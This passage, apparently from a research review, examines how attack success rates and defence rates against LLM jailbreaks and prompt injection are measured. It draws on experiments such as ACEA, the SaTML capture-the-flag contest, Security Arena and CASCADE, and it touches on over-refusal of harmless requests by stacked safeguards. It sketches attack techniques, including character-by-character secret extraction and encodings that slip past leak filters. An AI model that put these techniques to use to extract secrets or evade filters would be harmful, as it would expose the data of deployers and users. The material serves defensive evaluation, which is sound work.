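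Alotaibi and Ahmed found a more extreme case on Llama 2. One of their safeguards was a probe, a small classifier meant to detect harmful requests from the model's internal activity. It blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, or 64 per cent, but hardly changed which attacks succeeded. The correlation between outcomes with the probe and with no defence was 0.965, where 1 would mean that the probe changed nothing. A much simpler safeguard, based on unusual patterns in the text, blocked only 295 prompts, but its correlation was 0.520 because many of those prompts would have succeeded with no defence. Ranking the two by attributed defence rate would have put the probe first.

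These results support ACEA's decision to run blocked attacks. They also suggest that reports should include potency and the share of potent attacks stopped alongside the attributed rate.

### The experiment with four defences and four targets

Shen and colleagues tested whether their scores respond to the strength of a defence by running one attacker against four defences on four targets, with 30 rounds for each pair of defence and target. The attacker, which comes with ACEA, uses a language model to combine a technique, a pretext and a form of social pressure into a message.

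There were two designs of defence. The stronger one, a three-stage classifier, checks the message for suspicious phrases, asks a language model to rate its intent, and searches the chatbot's reply for confidential data. The minimal one asks a language model a single yes-or-no question about the message. Shen and colleagues ran each design with a large model and with a small one, which made four defences. They reported these ASRs, as a share of rounds:

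| Defence | Model behind it | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage | Large | 0.000 | 0.033 | – | 0.000 |
| Three-stage | Small | 0.000 | 0.000 | – | 0.000 |
| Minimal | Large | 0.044 | 0.000 | – | 0.633 |
| Minimal | Small | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.033 | 0.700 |

The target made the largest difference. With the weakest defence, the same attacker succeeded in none of 30 rounds against Target 2 and in 21 of 30 against Target 4. Luck in individual rounds is unlikely to explain this gap, because the results are compatible with true success rates of up to about 12 per cent for Target 2 and between about 51 and 85 per cent for Target 4. These intervals assume that rounds are independent, which is only roughly true because the attacker learns during a battle. The minimal defence with the large model shows the same contrast, with success rates of 0.000 and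 0.633.

The zeros are difficult to interpret on their own. Target 2 may have refused nearly everything, or the minimal filter in front of it may have worked well, and the ASR could be zero in either case. ACEA's other rates help to distinguish the two. In a separate run, a minimal filter had a defence rate of 1.000 and an attributed defence rate of 0.000, which means that the attacker obtained nothing in any round but the filter had stopped none of the attacks.

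Shen and colleagues also conclude that the design of a defence matters more than the model behind it. The results on Target 4 support this. The attacker never succeeded there against the three-stage design with either model, but succeeded against the minimal design in 19 of 30 rounds with one model and 21 of 30 with the other. The results on Target 2 do not support it, because the attacker's only success there was against the three-stage design with the large model. There is little evidence that the model matters when the design is weak, because 19 and 21 successes are nearly the same.

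The three-stage design may also have had an advantage on this platform, because its makers built the platform and planted the secrets. Its last stage searches for patterns typical of confidential data, and a filter written by people who know what the secrets look like could do better here than on a real bank's records. Shen and colleagues also ran two battles with attack and defence tools published by others. In one, the outside attacker succeeded in 23 of 26 rounds against a weak defence. These battles show that outside tools can connect to ACEA, but they were too few and too short to rank the tools.

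Results also varied a lot between runs. The 0.133 for the weakest defence on Target 1 is the average of three runs, which gave 0.200, 0.000 and 0.200. If each round had an independent 13.3 per cent chance of success, only about 1.4 per cent of 30-round runs would contain no successes. The variation therefore probably reflects more than luck in individual rounds, perhaps because an early success affects what the attacker tries next. If so, several separate runs would be more informative than one much longer run. Shen and colleagues repeated only the runs on Target 1, so every figure in the other three columns comes from a single run.

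### Choosing a target

Alotaibi and Ahmed's results confirm how much depends on the target. Their main attack succeeded about five times as often against undefended Vicuna as against undefended Llama 2. When they put seven safeguards in front of Llama 2, none of 300 attempts got through. But one of the seven, a separate model trained to recognise harmful text, cut attack success to 1.3 per cent by itself, which left too few successful attacks for the test to show whether the other six added anything.

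A tester who wants to compare defences therefore needs a permissive target, one that often gives in when undefended. Shen and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They also found that instructing a cautious model to be careless is no substitute. ACEA has a setting that instructs the chatbot to share too much under pressure. With this setting on, Target 1 had an ASR of 0.100 against the weakest defence, compared with the average of 0.133 without it. The figures are too imprecise to prove that the setting had no effect, but it clearly didn't make Target 1 as permissive as Target 4.

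The bank, by contrast, wants to know how often its own chatbot will leak, so it has to test that chatbot even if most attacks fail and leave the defence little to block. A filter that works well in front of a permissive model may not work as well in front of the bank's. On the same prompts, the SmoothLLM-style defence lowered attack success on Vicuna but not on Llama 2. The probe blocked none of the prompts optimised against Vicuna and 49 per cent of those optimised against Llama 2, though mainly in cases where the attack had failed to find a prompt that evaded the probe.

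Some measurements do carry over from one model to another. Three of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards use only the text to decide what to block, and their block rates were identical for both models on each kind of attack. The bank could reuse such a block rate for a known set of prompts, but it would still have to test its own chatbot to learn how many of the blocked prompts were dangerous.

Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a result describes a particular combination of defences, attacker and target. The attacker matters as much as the defences and the target. Their separate safety model let through 3 per cent of attempts by one automated attack on Vicuna and 19 per cent by another, although the second tried only a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. Shen and colleagues' main experiment used one attacker, so their figures for the three-stage defence might be quite different with another.

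### Missing records and false successes

ACEA keeps a detailed record of each exchange, but in this experiment it didn't record which models took part. The operator chooses the judge model in a settings file, and the results don't store its name, so Shen and colleagues don't name it. This makes their scores hard to reproduce, because Beyer and colleagues found differences of up to 25 per cent between two popular judges. Scores for other kinds of harm depend on the unidentified judge, but the problem is smaller for leaks, because the planted secret is a known number that either appears in the reply or doesn't.

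ACEA didn't record the target models either. Shen and colleagues inferred their identities afterwards by comparing the time of each battle with a log of requests and looking for a model that had received about one request per round. By this method, Target 1 was OpenAI's GPT-4o, Target 2 was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Target 3 was Google's Gemma 3 27B, and Target 4 was Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral. Several battles support the identification of Targets 1 and 4, but only one battle each supports that of Targets 2 and 3. Target 2 produced the zero in the headline comparison.

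Shen and colleagues say that Target 2 ran in only one pair, yet their table gives results for it against all four defences. They also say that the target used a different model from the attacker and the defence. But Ministral 3B was also the small model behind the defences, so the filter and the chatbot ran on the same model in the battles that gave 0.700. A filter that shares the chatbot's weaknesses may miss the messages that fool the chatbot. The effect was probably small here, because the filter with the large model did almost as badly.

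The table also pairs Target 3 with only the weakest defence. The attacker started from a different state in the Target 1 battles than in the others, so differences between that column and the rest could reflect the attacker as well as the target. The comparison between Targets 2 and 4 doesn't have this problem.

Even a complete record can count attacks as successes when they did not bypass the defence. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) lists several causes of this error in automated tests of a filter for financial services. The filter may have been offline, or designed to let messages through whenever its checker fails. The judge may have made a mistake, or the system may have scored a correct refusal as a success. People who checked the reported successes by hand found that the automated count could overstate the number of real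 bypasses.

In a paired round, a crashed filter can look just like a working filter that allowed the message. ACEA's check before the battle should catch an adapter that doesn't work at all, but the results need a separate label for one that fails later, such as in round 12. They also need a label for rounds without a usable verdict. If ACEA can't parse the judge's answer, it fills in conservative default scores and continues. This keeps a long battle running, but the results should show how many of the scores were defaults.

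### Harmless requests

Every message in the experiment came from an attacker, and Shen and colleagues report no test with harmless requests. A filter that blocked every message would therefore have matched or beaten all four of their defences on every rate, including the attributed defence rate and the share of potent attacks stopped.

Real defences can come close to this. Zhang and colleagues found that the configuration with the best safety score on Google's Gemini models refused between 74 and 100 per cent of comparable harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards together refused 83 of 100 harmless requests in front of Vicuna, and 398 of 400 in a larger set drawn from OR-Bench. Testing the safeguards one at a time wouldn't have predicted this, because no safeguard by itself had refused any of 23 of the 83 requests. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the way the model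 answers it, so they can cause new refusals when combined.

Refusals of harmless requests can also come from either the model or the defence. Undefended Vicuna refused 8 of the 100 requests, and two text filters left the total at 8. A system prompt that encouraged refusals raised it to 39 without blocking any messages, because it made the model itself more reluctant to answer. ACEA's round could distinguish the two with little change. The tester would send an ordinary customer's question, run the chatbot even if the filter blocks it, and have the judge check whether the undelivered reply would have helped.

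The choice of target affects this measurement too. Undefended Llama 2 refused half of the 100 harmless requests and 88 per cent of the OR-Bench set, so a defence had few useful answers left to spoil. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore suggest two low-compute runs on the undefended target before comparing defences, one with the attack and one with harmless requests. If the attack almost never succeeds, or the target already refuses most of the harmless requests, testing on another target will reveal more about the defences.

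## Deciding from fixed evidence whether an attack succeeded

Every rate in the previous section depends on a verdict for each round. For some goals, a program can produce that verdict without a judge's opinion by looking for something the testers chose in advance. The simplest case is a secret the testers planted.

### Planted secrets

Suppose the bank's testers put the invented account number 4417 0926 5530 among the chatbot's records. One attacker gets the reply "The number on file is 4417 0926 5530". Another gets "The number on file is 4462 8810 3975", which the chatbot made up. A judge model that can't see the records may well score both replies as leaks, but a program that searches the replies for the planted number counts only the first.

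*Adaptive Adversaries* gives two real examples from its platform, Security Arena, where a coding assistant had an earlier user's password in its context. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 declined to share the password, then printed it in full while explaining how to encode special characters. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, when asked for realistic test data, produced a database login with an invented password. The platform's check counted Claude's reply as a leak but not Gemini's.

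The planted string must be one that wouldn't turn up by accident. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) adds meaningless strings to the documents a chatbot retrieves, and treats any appearance of them in a reply as a sign of extraction. Testers also have to rule out that the attacker supplied the string, because the output alone doesn't reveal where its contents came from, as Feng and Stiller (2026) point out in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*. *AgentSecBench* (2026) controls for this by placing a secret marker in material the model shouldn't be able to reach, and leaving it out of a matching run.

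### Who defines success in ACEA

ACEA, the platform that pairs one attack with one defence, allows for attackers with different goals. One attacker may want confidential data, while another may want the chatbot to approve an unauthorised refund. Shen and colleagues argue that a platform with one built-in goal, such as leaking data, would record the second attacker as failing even when the refund went through. An attack that learns from its scores would then adjust towards a goal its attacker doesn't have.

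ACEA therefore fixes the basis for scoring once per battle, using the first of these that applies:

1. **Evidence markers.** If someone has declared what counts as proof, a match decides the round without a judge model. ACEA stores the matched marker so that a reader can check the verdict.
2. **The attacker's declared objective.** The judge model scores the round against this objective and nothing else.
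3. **The operator's declared objective.** This applies if the attacker declared none.
4. **No objective.** The judge model scores the round without a narrower question, and the record notes this.

Only evidence markers remove the need for a judge model's opinion. A declared objective makes the question more precise, but a judge model still has to answer it. Markers can give false results because ACEA uses them as declared. If the bank's testers chose "account number" as their marker, every refusal containing that phrase would count as a leak.

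### Success, partial and failure

ACEA gives each round one of three grades. "Success" means the attacker achieved the declared objective, and "failure" means the attacker obtained nothing. "Partial" means the attacker missed the objective but the target disclosed other confidential material, such as an override code instead of the account number.

An earlier version determined the score from two yes-or-no results and had no middle grade, so a partial round went to whichever counter registered it first. After one battle of 30 rounds ended with a score that summed to 27, Shen and colleagues added the middle grade to correct the error. Partial rounds now count towards neither the attack success rate (ASR) nor the defence rate, and appear separately as "incidental disclosures".

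Counting partial rounds as successes would also have made the totals add up, but it would have overstated how often an attacker can get the account number. Counting them as failures would have hidden from the bank that its chatbot gives away override codes. ACEA used to count any confidential disclosure as a success, so its older results aren't comparable with the newer ones.

### Asking the attacker for the secret

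*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, in which teams built defences around GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and then attacked one another's. Each defence protected a random string of six letters and digits in the system prompt. To score, an attacker had to submit the string to a separate checking service, with at most ten guesses per defence. There are about 57 billion such strings if capital letters count separately, so a lucky guess was very unlikely. The check tested whether the attacker had learned the string, whereas a text search shows only whether it appeared in a reply.

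Attackers broke all 44 accepted defences at least once, and 5,461 of the 137,063 chats ended in a correct guess. In many of those chats, the chatbot revealed the secret indirectly. Several defences deleted the secret from replies or changed its capital letters, so attackers had the chatbot describe the characters instead. A search for the exact string would have missed these leaks, but the attackers could reassemble the secret and submit it.

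Decoys didn't affect the accuracy of the check either. All three winning defences put false secrets in the system prompt. The checking service rejected these, but a judge without the real secret could easily have scored them as leaks.

The labels on individual chats are less reliable. If a team extracted one character per chat, only the last chat counted as successful. A team might also extract the secret in one chat but submit it later from a new, empty one. Debenedetti and colleagues examined a sample and found both problems rare. Some teams also confirmed a candidate without using up a guess, because the system could respond differently when the output contained the true secret.

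### Checking decisions and actions

Fixed checks can also cover what a system decides or does. Each of Security Arena's 21 scenarios has its own rule, and 17 of the rules start from named fields in the defender's reply. One assistant drafts replies to support tickets, and the attack succeeds if any draft contains a prohibited referral code. Another assesses suppliers, and the attack succeeds if a particular supplier gets a security score of at least 70. In a smart-home scenario, the attack succeeds only if the reply lists an unlock command or something similar as executed, rather than pending.

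If the target is an agent, meaning a language model that can use tools such as email or a payment system, a program can check its tool calls. The testers still have to decide how complete an attack must be to count as a success. *Render Before Reading* (2026) applies two standards to AgentDojo, a benchmark whose simulated environments include a bank. The strict standard, which is closer to measuring harm, requires the agent to complete the attacker's goal with the correct details, so a payment to the wrong account doesn't count. The relaxed standard also counts attempts with wrong or missing details, so it is closer to measuring how often the agent obeyed the attacker.

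Switching from a judge to a fixed check can change which model looks safer. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used both methods to score 26,220 undefended runs of agents facing prompt injection. A program looked for traces such as a stolen file or a modified credential. A judge model read the record of each run and decided whether the injected text had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. Averaged over 19 models, the attack success rate was 15.4 per cent according to the program and 19.6 per cent according to the judge.

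According to the judge, GPT-5.4 was much more robust than the small model Llama-3.2-3B, with an ASR of 12.6 per cent compared with 29.9. According to the program, GPT-5.4 was slightly less robust, at 19.6 per cent compared with 16.2. The two methods disagree partly because they define success differently, since an agent can start to follow an injected instruction without leaving a trace. But this can't explain why the program found more successful attacks on GPT-5.4 than the judge did. At least one of them was probably wrong about some of those runs.

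### Disguised leaks and untested prompts

A text search finds a secret only in the forms its programmer anticipated, which is also the weakness of an output filter that looks only for digits. It would also miss an account number split between two replies. Feng and Stiller's check strips spaces and punctuation before searching. It also decodes base64, a common way of representing data as plain characters, but only once, so a secret encoded twice would get past it. Adding more decoders helps, but an attacker who knows which ones are used can choose a form they don't handle.

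*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) combines a program with a judge model when the outcome is free text. The program extracts one field, such as the emails an agent sent to a particular person, and the judge answers one yes-or-no question about it. The judge answers three times, and the majority answer is used. The judge can still be wrong, but it has far less text to interpret than if it assessed the whole run.

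Even a perfect check scores only the attacks that the testers tried. Feng and Stiller planted secrets in openly available models, ran a fixed set of 4,096 prompts for each of 48 combinations of secret and model version, and found leaks in 30 combinations. Running only 256 of those prompts, chosen at random for each combination, would have found no leak in about 41 per cent of those 30, on average.

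### Refusals that leak and approvals that are correct

Several of Security Arena's checks ignore protected text that appears close to a refusal, so they can miss a leak in a reply such as "I can't tell you that the account number is 4417 0926 5530." In one scenario, a word in the protected email address itself triggered the refusal filter, so the check could ignore a leak of that address.

*Adaptive Adversaries* therefore rescored its battles with a broader check that searches the whole output, including refusals and quotations. In the main experiment, successes rose from 108 to 152 out of 945 battles. Two scenarios produced 40 of the 44 extra successes. In one of them, where a compliance assistant protects a confidential assessment, the original check found no successes in 45 battles and the broader check found 24.

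The broader check also reversed the order of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Under the original check, attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 25 of 315 battles and against GPT-5.4 in 30. Under the broader check, the figures were 48 and 34. However, some of the extra successes only repeat a string that the attacker had supplied. Such a reply may break a rule about what the system can print, but it gives the attacker no new information, so the broader figures aren't simply more accurate.

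A code-review scenario has the opposite problem. The attacker tries to get vulnerable code approved, and the check looks only for the verdict "approved". If the attacker submits a repaired version of the code and the reviewer correctly approves it, the check still counts the attack as a success. Excluding approvals whose text mentioned a repair removed 11 of this scenario's 17 successes in the main experiment. This correction is also imperfect, since a reply may claim a repair that nobody made.

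*Adaptive Adversaries* reports the number of successful battles under each check for six experiments, two of which share 135 battles:

| Experiment | Battles | Original check | Whole output | Whole output, repairs excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three attackers against three defenders | 945 | 108 | 152 | 141 |
| Larger repeat of three scenarios | 540 | 71 | 78 | 78 |
| With and without an added safety instruction | 540 | 180 | 181 | 144 |
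| Attacker with and without memory | 72 | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Defender with and without memory | 216 | 58 | 59 | 59 |
| One attacker, more battles per defender | 540 | 222 | 226 | 226 |

With both changes, the total rises by 31 per cent in the main experiment, falls by 20 per cent in the test of the safety instruction, and barely changes in the last two. The size of the error therefore depends heavily on which scenarios an experiment includes, and an estimate from one experiment can't be used to correct another.

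### Matches that aren't the intended harm

An output can satisfy a rule without causing the harm that the rule was meant to detect. The referral-code check counts a draft reply to the attacker's own ticket as a successful attack, even though no other customer would see it. Another check counts any prohibited account number in a list of tasks, even if the task containing it is to investigate a suspicious transfer.

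These details had a large effect on the results of a public competition that used the same scenarios. In the original records, attackers won 4,277 of 18,422 battles, or 23.2 per cent. In 838 of those wins, the defender's software had failed, for example by crashing or running out of time. Without these battles, the ASR was 19.6 per cent. It fell to 14.4 per cent under stricter checks that required the referral code to reach another customer, and to 13.2 per cent after further filters for repaired code and for tasks about preventing or investigating a transfer. The gap between the most and least successful defenders shrank from 44.7 to 21.0 percentage points.

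Rescoring stored battles can't fully replace running them again. Security Arena stops a battle at the first success and gives the attacker feedback from the check, so a different check could have changed what happened next. In the main experiment, 13 battles ended early because of an event that the published check doesn't count. If all 13 had continued and succeeded, the total number of successes would have been 121 instead of 108.

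### Harm that no marker can settle

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that evidence markers work only when someone can state the proof in advance, and that scores for open-ended harm are estimates. Suppose an attacker asks a chatbot how to make a poison. No particular string shows that the answer is useful. A list of technical terms would match a confident answer that is wrong throughout, and might miss a correct one in plain language. An answer that leaves out a step can still be dangerous if the reader could easily fill it in. Judging whether the advice would work requires expert knowledge, and testers can't safely try it out.

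Yes-or-no checks also don't record how severe a successful attack was. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that four of five benchmarks relied mainly on such checks, which it criticised as too coarse. If the bank counts successful rounds, a reply that reveals one account number raises the ASR as much as a reply that reveals a thousand.

Testers could avoid judges by keeping only goals that a program can check, but the results would cover a narrower set of risks. *Adaptive Adversaries* acknowledges that its scenarios concentrate on injection and disclosure. Debenedetti and colleagues make a similar point about their contest, which covered only secret extraction and led many teams to design methods specifically for six-character strings. A filter that deletes one known string could score well in such a test without blocking dangerous advice.

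A defence's failure on a checkable goal is more informative about other kinds of harm than its success. The defenders in the SaTML contest knew exactly which short string they had to protect, but attackers still extracted it from every defence. Debenedetti and colleagues expect filtering to be even harder when the forbidden content is a loosely defined idea, such as help with misinformation.

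## Making attack success rates comparable

Even when every verdict is correct, testers can combine the verdicts in several ways and call each result the attack success rate (ASR). The same attack on the same chatbot can then have an ASR of 0.10 in one paper and 0.79 in another.

### Four ways to count successes

Luo and Han distinguish the main versions of the attack success rate in their work on CASCADE, a framework for comparing defences. A goal is something the attacker wants, such as the bank's account number. A variant is one form of an attack, such as one of several templates.

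| Version of the ASR | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Average over attempts | Successful attempts ÷ all attempts |
| Any of *N* attempts | Goals with at least one success in *N* attempts ÷ all goals |
| Any variant | Goals that at least one variant achieves ÷ all goals |
| Within a query budget | Goals with at least one success, by any variant on any attempt, before the budget runs out ÷ all goals |

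Let *s* be 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one. The first version averages *s* over all attempts on all goals. The other three take the maximum of *s* for each goal, over attempts, variants or both, then average those maximums over the goals.

Suppose every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability of at least one success in *N* attempts is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 0.10, this probability is 0.10 for one attempt, 0.41 for five and 0.79 for fifteen, while the average success rate per attempt stays at 0.10. The bank needs the average to estimate how many hostile messages will get through. To assess the risk from a persistent customer who needs to get the account number only once, it needs the probability of at least one success in as many attempts as that customer can make.

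Real goals aren't all equally difficult, so this formula can be badly wrong. Luo and Han sent 100 harmful requests to several models with no attack applied, between 5 and 80 times each. The percentages for two of the models were:

| Attempts per goal | Vicuna, average over attempts | Vicuna, any attempt | GPT-4o, average over attempts | GPT-4o, any attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30.2 | 58 | 4.6 | 7 |
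| 15 | 32.4 | 83 | 4.6 | 7 |
| 36 | 32.0 | 94 | 4.9 | 8 |
| 80 | 32.9 | 98 | 4.6 | 11 |

With GPT-4o, only 11 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once in 80 attempts. If every request had the same 4.6 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt, about 98 per cent would have done so. GPT-4o must have answered a few of the requests often and refused nearly all the others every time.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by giving each goal its own probability of success, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). When *N* is large, the share of goals not yet achieved shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α). The exponent α is small when many goals are almost impossible to achieve. For example, if half the goals have not been achieved after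 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 20 per cent will still not have been achieved after 1,000. Using 100 attempts per goal, the method predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. It assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't directly apply to an attacker who learns from each refusal.

Feng and colleagues also found that some attacks improve faster than others with repeated attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower ASR than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Which of the two is stronger therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed, and readers can't see this if a paper reports results for only one attempt budget.

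### Choosing settings and arranging attempts

Most attacks also have settings, which can matter as much as the number of attempts. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran PAIR, the attack in which a second language model revises the prompt, with each of its three published sets of instructions and up to three rounds of revision. Against Mistral-7B, the best combination achieved 69 of 100 goals, but the average over all nine combinations was 39.7. With three rounds, 88 goals were achieved by at least one set of instructions. The researchers recommend reporting the best result, the average and the number of goals achieved by at least one setting, because the best setting may be far from typical and may miss goals that others achieve.

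The gap was even larger for an attack that teaches the target a code and then sends the request in it. Across 36 settings, the ASR against Mistral-7B averaged 16 per cent and reached 81 per cent at the best setting. Every goal succeeded under at least one setting, but some of the increase from 81 to 100 per cent may come from having 36 attempts instead of one. A tester could separate the effect of extra attempts from the effect of varying the settings by also running the best setting 36 times.

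Nguyen and colleagues show that the way attempts are arranged can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, a fictional-scenario attack with one reply per goal succeeded on 32 per cent of 50 goals. A rewriting attack succeeded on 64 per cent, but it had five searches of up to five rounds each. When they limited each attack to five replies per goal, the fictional-scenario attack rose to 66 per cent and the rewriting attack fell to 16 per cent. The rewriting attack also had one starting point instead of five, so the number of replies may not explain the whole fall. Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the full runs, but the fictional-scenario attack's swing from 32 points behind to 50 points ahead is large even for a sample of 50 goals.

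### When two rates measure the same thing

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when a difference between two ASRs supports a claim that one attack is stronger or one system is safer. In their medical trial analogy, if a new drug's two-year survival rate were higher than the old drug's three-year rate, that would not show that the new drug is better, however many patients took part.

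In their account, an ASR is an estimate of an underlying probability that an attack succeeds. To define that probability, a tester has to state what counts as success, which goals are of interest, what access and resources the attacker has, and how several attempts on a goal combine into one result. Two ASRs are then comparable if they meet two conditions:

- **Conceptual coherence.** A comparison of the two underlying probabilities would support the claim, even if the tester knew both exactly.
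- **Measurement validity.** Each ASR is an accurate estimate of its own probability.

Comparing one attempt with fifteen fails the first condition. Collecting more data can't fix this, and a confidence interval doesn't help because it covers only random variation in the sample.

The second condition can fail because of the goals. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a list of 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large study by Chu and colleagues. One of them asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, two clearly wouldn't, and seven were borderline. A model that answers such requests gets a higher ASR without being less safe. Comparing categories of harm has a similar problem, because the requests in one category may be easier to get answered than those in another.

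The judge can also make two equally safe targets look different, even when the same judge scores both, because its error rates can differ between targets. The expected reported ASR is the judge's sensitivity times the true success rate, plus its false-positive rate times the true failure rate. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on both targets and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both. On the first target, the judge detects 76 per cent of successes and has a 16 per cent false-positive rate, so the reported ASR is 0.46. On the second, it detects 90 per cent and has a 30 per cent false-positive rate, so the reported ASR is 0.60.

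These arguments show that a comparison can lack support, but not that its conclusion is false. They also don't apply to red-teaming that only looks for examples of failure. If a tester obtains the account number once, the bank has learned something important without measuring an attack success rate.

### A published comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues apply their first condition to a comparison of two attacks, Generation Exploitation and GCG. Generation Exploitation leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the target chooses its words. Its developers reported an ASR of 0.89 against Llama 2 13B, compared with 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective.

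For each goal, Generation Exploitation collected 392 replies, 8 under each of 49 settings. A scoring model chose the most promising reply, and a judge decided whether it counted as a success. GCG collected one reply per goal. If each reply independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 replies is 98 per cent.

Chouldechova and colleagues then collected 49 replies per goal under every setting. The ASR for a single reply was about 0.2 under nearly all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. But the share of goals with at least one success in the 49 replies rose as the settings became more random. Greater randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but it gave a small chance to others that had almost none before, and repeated attempts turned those small chances into successes. The high ASR therefore came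 from combining random settings with many attempts.

The published figures therefore don't show whether Generation Exploitation or GCG is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 chances as well, by using prompts from 392 of the 500 steps in its search. This would equalise the number of replies but not the computing. GCG's search probably needs far more computing than generating 392 short replies, so Generation Exploitation might still be stronger on an equal computing budget. Researchers who claim that one attack is better need to state which resource they held equal.

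### Repeating the plain request

Chu and colleagues allowed attacks about 50 attempts per goal but sent each plain request only once. On Llama 2 7B, the best attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.88, and most of the others were below 0.6. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, the ASR was 0.83. They used a different judge, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but many of the attacks may have been no better than repeating the plain request.

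This baseline also varies between studies. Three groups repeated plain harmful requests to the 7B chat version of Llama 2:

| Study | Goals | Temperature | Attempts per goal | Goals achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and Han | 100 | 1.0 | 80 | 9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 | 0.8 | 100 | 50% |
| Chouldechova and colleagues | 160 | 2.0 | 50 | 83% |

The studies had different goals, judges and settings. They also allowed different numbers of attempts, but that can't explain the differences in ASR, since the study with the fewest attempts has the highest ASR. When Nguyen and colleagues checked their own results manually, they got an ASR of roughly 42 per cent, which suggests that judge error accounts for only a small part of the gap between 9 and 50 per cent.

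A researcher therefore can't reuse a baseline from another paper. Nguyen and colleagues recommend sending the unmodified requests with the same settings and the same number of attempts as the attack. They also suggest plotting success against the number of attempts, to distinguish a target that refuses consistently from one that has a low chance of failing each time. The bank should run this baseline at its chatbot's own temperature, because its customers can't raise it.

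### CASCADE's equal budgets

Luo and Han built CASCADE around a fixed query budget. Every attacker sends a single message directly to the target and sees only the text of the reply. They sorted the 19 attacks into five groups and gave every attack in a group the same number of attempts per goal:

| Group | Attempts per goal |
|---|---|
| Prompts computed on another model | 15 |
| Templates that dictate the style of the answer | 5 |
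| Templates that give the model a persona | 5 |
| Templates that disguise the request | 36 |
| Attacks in which a language model writes the prompts | 80 |

An attack with one variant can use all 15 attempts on it, whereas an attack with five variants tries each three times. This removes the advantage of having more variants, but it doesn't make attack success rates comparable between groups, because an attack with 80 attempts has far more chances to succeed than one with 5.

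Each group therefore has its own baseline of repeated plain requests, which changes how some of the results look. In the 80-attempt group, the best attack on Vicuna was ReNeLLM, which succeeded on 91 per cent of goals, but the plain requests succeeded on 98 per cent. On GPT-4o, ReNeLLM succeeded on 87 per cent and the plain requests on only 11 per cent, so the attack made a large difference there.

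CASCADE then selects defences in four steps:

1. **Choose the attacks.** Luo and Han ran all 19 attacks on six undefended models and chose five to represent the groups: Adaptive, DSN, Refusal, SeqBreak and ReNeLLM. They dropped the persona group, which did worse than plain requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.
2. **Remove defences that spoil answers.** For each stage of the system, they measured how single defences and combinations affected answers to ordinary requests. Among combinations of the same size, they kept the four with the smallest loss.
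3. **Attack the remaining defences.** They ran the five attacks, with the same budgets as before, and selected defences for each stage according to safety, usefulness and memory.
4. **Combine the stages.** They joined the selected defences into longer pipelines and tested usefulness and safety again.

### Scoring safety and usefulness

For safety, CASCADE calculates the relative fall in ASR (the defence success rate from the first section) for each attack and then averages the results:

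Fall in ASR = average over attacks of (ASR without the defence − ASR with it) ÷ ASR without it

For usefulness, Luo and Han use the win rate from AlpacaEval, the comparison of the system's answers with a reference model's. The change in usefulness is:

Change in usefulness = average over targets of (win rate with the defence − win rate without it) ÷ win rate without it

For example, if a defence lowers the win rate from 84.2 to 78.9 per cent, the relative change is −6.3 per cent. The measure covers both refusals and answers that the defence has made worse.

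Without this second score, adding another filter nearly always looks like an improvement. When Luo and Han added a perplexity filter to their three best input filters, the average reduction in ASR rose from 94.2 to 95.4 per cent, but the loss of usefulness also rose, from 9.9 to 11.5 per cent. The bank might reasonably decide that the small gain in safety wasn't worth the worse answers.

### Results for single and combined defences

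The main results, in per cent, include these:

| Defence | Where it acts | Average fall in ASR | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Input | 19.2 | −8.9 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Input | 54.0 | −0.8 |
| WildGuard | Input | 79.9 | −9.6 |
| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard | Input | 86.7 | −9.6 |
| Self-reminder | Input rewriting | 18.1 | −6.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Output | 67.0 | −4.1 |
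| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | Output | 83.7 | −7.4 |
| Two input filters, then two output filters | Input and output | 94.6 | −7.8 |
| Two input filters, self-reminder, then three output filters | All three stages | 97.4 | −9.2 |

The self-reminder adds safety instructions to the user's message, and the other named defences in the table are filters. Luo and Han recommend the last pipeline in the table when safety matters most, the four-filter pipeline when usefulness matters most, and Prompt Guard 2 with WildGuard when memory is limited. In their test, the last pipeline added about 2.2 seconds to the average response, while the four-filter pipeline added about half a second.

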